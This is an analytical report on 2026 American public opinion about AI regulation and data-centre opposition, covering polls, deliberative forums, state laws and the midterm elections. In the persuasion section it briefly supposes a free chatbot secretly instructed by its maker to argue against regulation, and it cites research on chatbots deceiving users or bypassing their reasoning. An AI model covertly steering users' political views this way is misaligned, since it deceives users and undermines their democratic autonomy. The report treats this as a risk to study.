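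Participants in July supported six policies whether or not they feared catastrophe. Most were safety measures, including government testing, incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince people that AI could end humanity before asking them to support a testing law. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general.

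### Data centres turned people against construction, not AI

Opposition to data centres has grown far faster than demand for AI regulation. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that the share of American voters against building them nationally rose from 14% in March 2025 to 53% in April 2026. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area, 48% of them strongly, according to Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which reports a Gallup poll. (The 48% is a share of all respondents.)

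The Annenberg figure for the summer was lower, at 61%, but its question did not mention AI and let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, as a quarter did. Strong opposition accounted for all of the 12-point rise since early spring, growing from 31% to 44%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's full results show that the share saying government had done "too little" to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +7.2.

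The figures don't show that anger about data centres has no effect on support for AI rules. In the spring, 65% already said "too little". If the people who turned against data centres resembled everyone else, only about a third of them could have switched to that answer. Even if they all had, demand for regulation would have risen by only about four points (0.35 × 12), which is well within the interval. The figures are better evidence against the idea that opposition to data centres replaced demand for AI rules. If it had, the share saying "too little" should have fallen, and a fall of more than about two points is unlikely.

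Later in the year, demands for regulating AI and data centres were almost equally common. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) report in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78% thought the same about data centres. They describe distrust of big technology companies as a key predictor of wanting regulation, and 71% did not trust these companies at all to develop data centres in society's interest. This distrust could lead people to want both kinds of regulation without either demand causing the other.

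At least some opposition to data centres seems to be about AI itself. *Data centers are Americans’ least favored form of development* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports its August survey of 2,007 adults. Most respondents supported building data centres for online banking or video streaming, but fewer supported building them to train AI models. Offices for an AI laboratory were also less popular than data centres for banking, although an office uses far less power.

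But pollsters can also steer people towards local complaints. In March, 53% of respondents chose to limit AI data centres because they "use too much electricity, land, and water", and 25% chose to welcome them for jobs and investment, according to Verasight's *More Americans want to limit AI data centers than welcome them* (2026). Someone who wanted limits because she feared AI had to endorse the reason given, even if she didn't share it. Many Americans were also unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them even as opinion worsened, according to Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), a Pew Research Center report.

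### What New York paused

New York restricted data-centre construction in July 2026 but did not ban it outright. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that a project that needs only local permits may be able to go ahead. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

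Izaguirre (2026) writes in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* that the pause lasts up to a year. According to the law firm, it lasts until the state finishes an environmental review, and the order sets no deadline for that review. The review covers energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities, but not the testing of AI models.

The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill with a one-year pause for facilities above 20 megawatts. The bill also requires environmental assessments, new rates for electricity and water, and labour protections, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* that the bill was still on its way to the governor in early December.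 These measures address the complaints of people who live near data centres, but a company could comply with all of them and still train a dangerous model in the state.

### Can anger about AI's other harms help safety rules?

Some campaigners want to use resistance to data centres as leverage. An opinion article in The Guardian (2026) argued that blocking construction could help the public demand safety rules and a say over AI. AI companies need somewhere to run their models, so a community that can delay construction has bargaining power.

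The best evidence that voters would accept such a bargain comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). Voters chose to keep out a local data centre with no AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%, but chose to allow one with safeguards by 47% to 38%. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker protections, but apparently not electricity or water, so people whose only complaint was their power bill would have had little reason to change their answer.

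The safeguards came as a package, so the poll can't show how much of the change came from safety rules rather than worker protections. The institute also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans "would accept" a data centre with safeguards. Those figures seem to come from a choice between data centres with and without safeguards, with no option to refuse both, so the 47% is a better guide to acceptance.

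The forum post on extinction messages cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public attention began with the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material on social media, and Parliament eventually passed much broader duties for online platforms. Ministers have since extended them to AI chatbots. But that campaign and the law concerned the same companies and much the same harm. Going from concern about noise and power bills to support for bioweapons tests is a bigger step, and the post warns that public pressure could produce the wrong demands or split along party lines.

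Some complaints may divide the parties more than others. AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to human control and protecting workers but differed on environmental harm. Campaigners who tie safety rules to environmental objections could therefore lose some Republican support, even though most Republicans in the Annenberg survey opposed having a data centre near them.

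In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political matter. Neither of the message tests included slop as a theme. People angry about fake videos may be satisfied with labels or better moderation.

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the fight over construction may distract from larger problems. They think AI companies can tolerate losing a good share of their proposed sites, and would rather argue about how fast they can build than about how their products should be used. Local victories also may not last. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials rejected a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build it.

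However, they worry mainly about corporate power and regard much of the talk of "AI safety" as marketing by rival companies. They would probably see a campaign focused on catastrophic risks as another distraction. One cause can thus crowd out another without any change in the polls. A resident who wants both a safety law and a quieter town may spend her one free evening at the meeting about the data centre.

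## Does public support formed in these ways make AI rules democratically legitimate?

Broad public support gives AI rules some democratic legitimacy, even though that support depends partly on how people happened to encounter AI. It is a better argument for regulating AI in general than for any particular law. A law also needs a fair procedure and good results, which polls can't provide.

### Popularity, procedure and results

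A rule is democratically legitimate if the people who live under it have good reason to accept it, including those who would have voted against it. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from responding to what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the procedure that turns citizens' wishes into rules is fair, open and accountable.

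Even if most voters want a law that makes developers test their models, companies might have drafted it in private, or the tests might miss the dangers that matter. The results of safety rules are especially hard to judge, because when the rules work, the harm they were meant to prevent doesn't happen.

A poll showing that most Coloradans want AI regulated would not settle whether the state's AI law was delayed and revised fairly. The law covers software that makes decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. Legislators could not agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed it until June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* blames the delay on industry pressure during a weekend of negotiations. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that the governor then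 called together a working group, which met behind closed doors and unanimously agreed on a new version. Business and technology groups had often disagreed with civil rights and labour groups, so both sides presumably got something, but outsiders could not watch them bargain.

Americans don't seem to want public opinion alone to decide AI rules. In an October 2025 University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, respondents said 57% of future public debate about AI policy should go to science and 42% to the public's values (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

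### Opinion as an accident of exposure

If people's opinions on AI rules depend more on their circumstances than on their judgement, majority support might be weak evidence of which rules are wise. This would be the case if, for example, a claims clerk who has to use a chatbot and a student who chooses to use one would hold each other's opinions after swapping places. Experiments give this worry some support. In Britain, half an hour with ChatGPT lowered support for limits on AI by eight percentage points. In the United States, a short text about politicians using AI to deceive voters raised support for halting AI development by nine points.

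Some survey answers may not express an opinion at all. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse argued that many people answer survey questions about subjects they have hardly considered. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes, and Converse inferred them partly from how often the same people changed their answers between interviews. Polls about rules for advanced AI are likely to collect non-attitudes, since few people have had a reason to think about such rules before being asked.

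John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives a less bleak account. It argues that people hold many considerations, some of which conflict, and answer survey questions based on whichever come to mind. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have agreed with both. These beliefs are consistent, but someone who holds both may want strict rules the day after a scandal and lighter ones the day after AI helps diagnose her mother.

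Such shifts in opinion matter more when the majority is small. After using ChatGPT, 58% of the British participants still wanted limits. A similar shift could reverse a closer result, such as the one among American voters, who would allow a local data centre with safeguards by 47% to 38%. The experiments can't show how much of the original majority came from years of films and headlines, because people in every group had already seen them.

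### Why such opinions can still count

Opinions on other subjects have equally accidental sources. People whose street has flooded want better drains, and people from mining towns often see coal differently from people who have never met a miner. If accidental exposure disqualified an opinion, few majority opinions on any subject would count. This comparison shows only that accidental sources don't make opinions about AI worse than other opinions. Opinions about AI may still be more out of date, because AI changes quickly and someone may be judging today's systems by a chatbot she tried in 2023.

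Errors can also cancel out when many people answer a survey. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argue in *The Rational Public* (1992) that this makes collective opinion more sensible than many of the individual answers behind it. Random answers can't create a large majority, because they pull the total towards an even split.

In the Annenberg survey, for example, 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Suppose that 30% of respondents had no real opinion and half of them said "too little". They would contribute 15 percentage points to the total. The other 53 points would have to come from the 70% with a real opinion, about 76% of whom would have said "too little". Even if everyone without an opinion had said "too little" just to be agreeable, 54% of those with a real opinion would still have said it.

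However, mistakes that people share don't cancel out. According to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If 1,001 people each have a 52% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. This is true only if they make their mistakes independently, so it doesn't apply to people who have all read the same misleading story.

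Experience can also give people knowledge that others lack. In the Wisconsin survey, 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. A packer whose shifts are set by a program knows things about it that a minister doesn't. If his experience makes him want stricter rules on scheduling software, that is a reason to listen to him.

This reply is much weaker for safety rules, because almost nobody has firsthand experience of a dangerous model and people have to rely on specialists to tell them about the risk. Relying on specialists can also be legitimate, since voters can decide that they want protection from serious harm and leave the test methods to specialists who answer to an elected government. Majority support for safety testing is therefore a good reason to set up a regulator, though it doesn't help much in deciding which models to test.

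### Whose encounters count?

Many democratic theorists think that everyone a decision affects should have some say in it. The people AI affects most may not be those who use it most. For example, someone who avoids AI can still lose work to it. Rutgers found that Americans are far less comfortable with AI when it makes decisions about them than when they use it as a tool. Frequent users mainly learn how a chatbot can help them, while job applicants may learn how software can hurt their chances.

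Officials may also see AI differently from the people they serve. The Norwegian research project fAIrgov surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025) reports that administrators were the most optimistic that AI would improve public services and the most willing to use it to resettle refugees. Citizens were the most sceptical. They also said they knew the least about AI, which may explain part of the difference, but they would also have to live with the decisions made using the administrators' software. Officials who consult mainly one another could easily overestimate how much use of AI the public will accept.

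Elections give more weight to the opinions of people who vote. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,840 registered voters. Of those who voted in the 2024 general election, 59% wanted AI "significantly regulated", compared with 50% of those who did not vote. The share was 71% among people who voted in the 2024 primaries, which choose the parties' candidates. The figure for the whole sample was 57%, so general elections barely distort opinion on this question, but candidates who worry about a primary face an electorate noticeably keener on regulation. These figures don't adjust for age or education, so they don't show that political engagement itself makes people want regulation.

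Even the non-voters in that survey were registered and could have voted, but children and most immigrants without citizenship can't. A fifteen-year-old may talk to chatbots more than her parents do, and a packer without citizenship may work under software he can't vote to regulate. American safety rules also affect people abroad who use American models or could be harmed by their misuse. Polls of American adults may reach the packer, but they leave out the teenager and everyone abroad.

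One remedy is to give more weight to the people a rule affects most. Workers under algorithmic management have a special claim to shape the rules on scheduling software, because they know and bear its effects. But an attack with a stolen AI model could harm anyone, so everyone's opinion on rules against the theft of dangerous models should count equally, whether or not they use AI.

Most Americans feel they have little influence over AI. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a May survey of 1,000 adults, 49% felt they had no say at all in how companies and government develop and regulate it, and another 30% felt they had "not much". The question combines influence over how companies design their products, which customers rarely expect, with influence over how government regulates them, which citizens can expect.

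Feeling powerless can damage legitimacy even when people do have power. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) describes people's confidence that they can take part in politics and be heard as the strongest driver of trust in government. People who lack that confidence may distrust even a law that does what they want.

### Does deliberation change what people want?

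Deliberation might make people's opinions depend less on how they happened to encounter AI, because it gives people with different experiences the same information and time to discuss it. People can evidently look beyond their own experience, since workers in Margalit and Raviv's study revised their views when they read new information. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the aim as learning what the whole public would think under good conditions.

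In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) tested this in Norway in June and September 2022. They recruited 207 people through the population register. Of these, 118 discussed whether the government should use AI to settle refugees, to choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and to decide on parole. The other 89 were a comparison group and discussed carbon capture. In *Enhancing public sector AI*, Arnesen describes a five-hour online discussion event with an automated moderator.

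The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), reports that support for using AI rose by about 0.85 to 1.0 points more on a seven-point scale among people who discussed it than in the comparison group. Their average view of using AI in parole moved from slightly against to slightly in favour. Much of the initial scepticism may therefore have come from knowing little about these uses. But the researchers measured opinions on the day of the discussion, and they asked about using AI, not about regulating it.

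A much larger deliberation changed fewer opinions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people in four countries for a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares their answers on 36 proposals with those of 1,108 people who did not deliberate. The table counts the proposals on which participants' views changed clearly more or less than the comparison group's. The last two columns show participants' answers before and after the weekend.

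| Country | Proposals with a clear change (of 36) | Had used a chatbot (%) | Thought AI had a positive impact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7 | 62 → 74 | 78 → 82 |
| Germany | 8 | 62 → 69 | 56 → 61 |
| Spain | 11 | 64 → 74 | 66 → 75 |
| United States | 4 | 60 → 71 | 50 → 54 |

Views clearly changed in 30 of 144 comparisons across the four countries, when chance alone would produce about seven. The United States had four changes, not many more than the two or so expected by chance. If most opinions had been empty, a weekend of arguments and expert answers should have changed more of them, unless changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The study could also have missed small shifts because it had only a few hundred people per country.

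The comparison is imperfect because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the comparison group completed the second survey. Those who spent a weekend deliberating were probably more motivated. In Germany, the two groups already differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the deliberation.

Deliberation also did little to reduce disagreement between AI users and non-users. American users were 20 to 30 points more likely than non-users to think people should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Such gaps generally narrowed only slightly, and in Brazil the gap over offensive chatbots widened. Different values may partly explain these gaps, or a weekend of discussion may be too short to offset months of using or avoiding AI.

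The weekend was also an encounter with AI, since many participants first tried a chatbot around then. The same thing happened at a forum in October 2024 with around 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants' views of AI also became more favourable in several countries, but discussion, expert briefings and using AI could each have contributed.

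None of these events asked people to judge a safety law, though another deliberation in October 2025 came closer. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, with comparison groups of 273 and 67. This design can show whether support for an actual law survives discussion. But the law covers software that makes decisions about people, not the testing of powerful generative models.

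### Who takes part in deliberation?

Few people accept an invitation to deliberate. The Norwegian researchers started with 24,001 people and recruited fewer than 1% of them. Among participants, 61% had higher education and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 36% and 69% of non-participants.

Organisers can correct some of this imbalance. For a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, they wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of the 734 who answered a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them, adjusting the odds so that the group would resemble the population. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 49% of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 37.5% of the final group. However, the technical subject may have discouraged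 people who felt unfamiliar with AI from answering the survey, and 87% of those who answered had used an AI tool. An assembly can therefore be balanced by age and education but still include too few non-users.

Using AI to run the discussion could make that worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), an experiment in Germany, found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, and expected its quality to be lower. People who saw more benefits in AI were less put off. Those most worried about AI might therefore stay away from events meant to gather their views.

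Even a perfectly balanced group no longer represents public opinion once its members have changed their minds. A government that follows 40 well-informed citizens when most people disagree with them may get a better rule, but it loses some popular consent. The case for a rule is stronger when both the citizens' group and the wider public want it. In the Swiss survey, 70% wanted public authorities to strictly control AI development, and the assembly later proposed a federal AI office and ethical legislation.

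Hearing the case against regulation doesn't seem to eliminate support for it. In a survey described in the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals Congress was considering.

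### Persuasion and manipulation

Companies and campaigners can deliberately shape how people encounter AI. A company can give away a helpful chatbot, and a campaign group can pay for videos about AI disasters. Both may hope to change which rules people support, but that alone doesn't make either manipulative, because trying to change minds is an ordinary part of democracy.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) sets out three worries about chatbots' influence on political opinion: it could favour one political side, lead people away from the truth, or undermine their autonomy by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. The last two are the best guide to manipulation, because almost all political persuasion favours a side. A useful test is whether people would still accept the influence if they knew how it worked and who was behind it.

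A sponsored video would probably pass if it names its sponsor and describes a real incident accurately, but it would fail if it hid the sponsor or invented the incident. A campaigner may start with jobs because her listeners care about them, and then explain why she also worries about dangerous models. But she is deceiving her listeners if she tells them that a law on testing models for weapons risks will save their jobs. A free chatbot passes if people just find it useful, but fails if its maker has secretly instructed it to argue against regulation.

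People can also steer opinion by choosing what others discuss. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies were involved, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants were open to using agents for medical or financial tasks if there were safeguards, such as the agent asking for approval before completing an action. Outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, which helps protect against manipulation. But even balanced materials on how agents should ask for permission would do little to help participants decide whether the law should forbid some agents.

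Hewitt and colleagues also measured chatbots' influence by asking 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six leading models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned chatbots themselves and came from the 2023 forum with Meta. The policy conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had, while the travel conversations did not. Unlike deliberation, however, talking to a chatbot did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

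This is reassuring about those conversations, but a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by different means. Hewitt and colleagues say that a departure from deliberative results would be especially worrying if it benefited the model's maker. AI regulation would be an obvious subject on which to check for this. Researchers could compare how people's views on safety rules change when they talk with different companies' chatbots and when they deliberate with one another.

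## Would the support, and the laws built on it, last?

Majority support for regulating AI will probably last, but the laws built on it are less secure. Most voters rank AI well below the cost of living as an issue, and few would notice if a state stopped requiring AI developers to publish their safety plans, though the developers would notice at once.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

Researchers can measure how settled opinions are by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating the answers. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early spring and summer 2026. Their answers correlated at 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country and at 0.55 on new data centres in their area. Annenberg doesn't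 give a correlation for the regulation question.

These correlations are moderate, but people's expectations of AI were about as stable as their reports of how often they had used it in the past month, which correlated at only 0.66.

Some of the inconsistency is noise, because a person who hesitates between "somewhat negative" and "very negative" may choose differently each time. If two interviews on the same day would have had a correlation of 0.8, dividing by 0.8 removes that noise and raises the four-month correlations to 0.80 for AI's impact and 0.69 for data centres. But the figure for AI's impact probably overstates stability. It covers only 1,089 people, apparently because the center left out those who answered "not sure", who probably have the least settled views.

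A correlation also doesn't measure any change that everyone shares. If every respondent had moved one step towards opposing data centres, the average would have shifted a lot, but the correlation would have stayed close to 1. Opposition actually rose by 12.5 points among the repeat respondents, who also changed position relative to one another.

The share of repeat respondents who said the government had done "too little" on regulation rose by 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.1. That could mean 4% switched to that answer and hardly anyone abandoned it, or that 20% switched to it and nearly 17% abandoned it. In the second case, many individual opinions would be unstable even though the majority was steady, but a law's survival depends more on the majority. Navigator Research found that support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. That shows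 no sign of decline yet, but ten months is short compared with how long laws last.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

People call AI regulation urgent when a pollster asks only about AI, but few choose it over other problems. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026), 1,002 registered voters rated how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) discusses the result of an NBC News poll that asked voters for the most important issue facing the country. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people after November's midterm elections what had driven their votes.

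| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | AI regulation is extremely or very urgent | 77 |
| Navigator Research, October | AI is one of the top five issues | 21 |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the most important issue | 3 |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove my vote | 1 |

A voter can think AI regulation is urgent and still care more about her rent. In the Navigator Research survey, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% chose jobs and the economy, and 41% chose health care, while AI was about level with crime and taxes.

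Some of that economic worry may also be about AI. Reason points out that voters' main complaint about data centres is that they could raise electricity prices, so a person who names the cost of living may be thinking of data centres. The low figures for AI could therefore understate how much data centres matter to voters. They are less likely to understate concern about dangerous models, which has little to do with the cost of living.

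AI is becoming more salient, meaning it matters more to people relative to other issues. The share who put it in their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. But the fastest growth came during an election campaign full of advertisements about data centres, and some of that increase may disappear now that the campaign is over.

Low salience makes it easier for politicians to ignore a majority. A legislator who votes to weaken an AI safety law may annoy two-thirds of her voters but lose very few of their votes.

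### Did AI change votes in 2026?

AI clearly mattered to voters when it was directly on the ballot. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local contests over data centres on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Mills quotes Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, as saying that Democrats and Republicans voted much the same way in the places that passed restrictions. But the measures were about buildings and land, and at least one, in Kansas, was about battery storage, so they don't show how people would vote on a law about testing AI models.

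It is much harder to tell whether AI changed votes for candidates. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports an exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power in which voters in battleground contests preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points. But voters can prefer a party on one issue without voting for it because of that issue, and Climate Power has an interest in showing that the issue wins elections.

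CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most people who opposed them voted for Democrats. Most opponents would have voted for Democrats even if data centres had changed no votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose them. In an August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, describes these results and suggests that the backlash contributed to the Democratic victory. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre, yet they predominantly voted Republican.

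Reason cites a contrary result, that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This may be because campaigns ran such advertisements mainly in difficult races. Or, as Reason suggests, candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so voters could not use the issue to choose between them. In Texas, for example, the Republican governor Greg Abbott had become more sceptical of data centres before he lost, according to an adviser to Democratic campaigns quoted by Mills.

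The losing candidates' records are also hard to interpret. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats had favoured faster AI adoption. That would suggest voters penalised this position only if it was less common among Republicans who won in similar districts.

The AI industry's election spending had little success. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation, while Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline", and she lost. But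 most Republicans backed by either network also lost, and a general swing against Republicans explains these losses more simply than voters' views on AI do. If voters had been choosing between the networks' positions on AI, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

### Could the parties split the majority?

In the Annenberg survey, opinions on AI regulation differed more by party than by AI use. In the summer, 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans, a gap of 22 points with a margin of error of about seven. The gap between heavy users and non-users was only eight points and could be due to chance.

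The party gap shrinks when pollsters ask about rules instead of the government's record. It was 13 points in the Navigator Research survey, which asked whether people wanted more regulation, and five in the Rutgers survey, which asked them to choose between strict and minimal regulation. In the Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Since a Republican is president, a Democrat who says the government has done "too little" may partly be criticising him. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI. Under a Democratic president, the 22-point gap could shrink without anyone changing their mind about the rules.

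A greater danger to the majority is that party leaders could steer their supporters to opposite sides. A June 2025 study by researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center found AI less polarised than climate science. In the center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, the study's lead author, Dror Walter, concludes that AI had not become a partisan subject for Americans, "at least not yet". The study asked about AI scientists and their work, not regulation.

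Since then, the parties have swapped places on a related question. Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence hardly changed, so the reversal is visible only when the results are split by party. Trump took office between the two surveys, so party cues are a plausible explanation, but the surveys can't rule out others. Both surveys also used online quota samples, so part of the shift could come from differences in who took part.

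Even after that reversal, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Party affiliation can evidently influence how much people trust AI without dividing them on whether to regulate it.

Data centres are a tougher test of party cues, and Republican voters did not follow their party on them. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security but far apart on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Yet in the Annenberg surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose between spring and summer by 15 points among Republicans, to 54%, and by 12 points among Democrats, to 69%.

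Support for safety rules may be more vulnerable to party cues than this suggests. A Republican who worries about his electricity bill has a personal reason to disagree with the president about data centres. Few people have comparable experience of dangerous models, so most may rely more on politicians they trust. A partisan split could begin with foreign policy, because a safety treaty could divide people who agree on safety tests. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

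Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, so for now each has a reason to compete for the majority.

### Wider use or a serious incident

Wider use of AI threatens support less than a party split does. Based on the Annenberg figures, support would fall by only about five points even if everyone became a heavy user and came to think like current heavy users. Generational change poses no clear threat. Voters under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to call AI regulation urgent in the Fox News poll (69% against 84%), but slightly more likely to say the government had done too little in the Annenberg survey (74% against 70%).

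A large majority already supports regulation, so a serious incident would probably do more to make AI important to voters than to add supporters. It might push AI to the top of voters' concerns for several weeks and give legislators a chance to act. If attention then faded as quickly as the effects of one-sided messages do in experiments, most of it would be gone before a legislature that took a year to write a bill had finished.

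An incident could also split the coalition behind AI rules. The 2025 Annenberg article notes that Republicans' confidence in medical scientists fell after the Covid-19 pandemic. A crisis in which experts demanded costly restrictions on AI might likewise raise support in one party and lower it in the other. And if the incident involved a company that had fully complied with a safety law, supporters could call the law too weak and opponents could call it useless.

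### What happens to demand after a law passes?

People often want less new regulation once they have some. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out the thermostatic model of opinion in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), a study of American views on government spending. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In the same way, the model predicts that demand for a policy rises when there is too little of it and falls once the government supplies more. As an equation:

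demand for more = the level of policy people want − the level they think they have

Suppose someone wants AI regulation at level 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and thinks it is now at level 3. Her demand for more is 4. If Congress passes a law that raises the level to 6, her demand falls to 1, although she still wants level 7. If a serious incident then makes her want level 9, her demand rises to 3.

The Annenberg question asks people to compare the regulation they want with what the government has already done. If Congress passed a strong safety law, the share saying "too little" could fall from 68% to, say, 45% because voters were satisfied, though opponents of the law might call it a backlash. A real backlash would raise the share saying "too much", which was 8% in both waves. The Rutgers question is a better guide to how much regulation people want because it doesn't ask them to judge what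 the government has already done.

The model works only if people notice the policy. California's safety law had been in force for about six months by the summer survey, and the national share saying "too little" had not fallen since spring. This is unsurprising because only about one in nine Americans lives in California, and few Californians could describe the law. State laws may therefore leave most of the demand for federal rules in place.

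The same inattention makes repeal easier. In theory, repealing a law revives public demand for it. The Affordable Care Act became more popular when Republicans in Congress tried to repeal it in 2017, but in that case millions of people stood to lose their health insurance. If a state repealed an AI safety law, demand might not return until something went wrong.

### Who defends a law?

Laws also change the politics around them. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Paul Pierson, 1993) describes how policies give people resources and incentives that affect what they later demand from government, a process called policy feedback. The standard example is the American state pension, which sends money to tens of millions of retired people. They know where the money comes from, have organised to protect it, and would notice within a month if it stopped.

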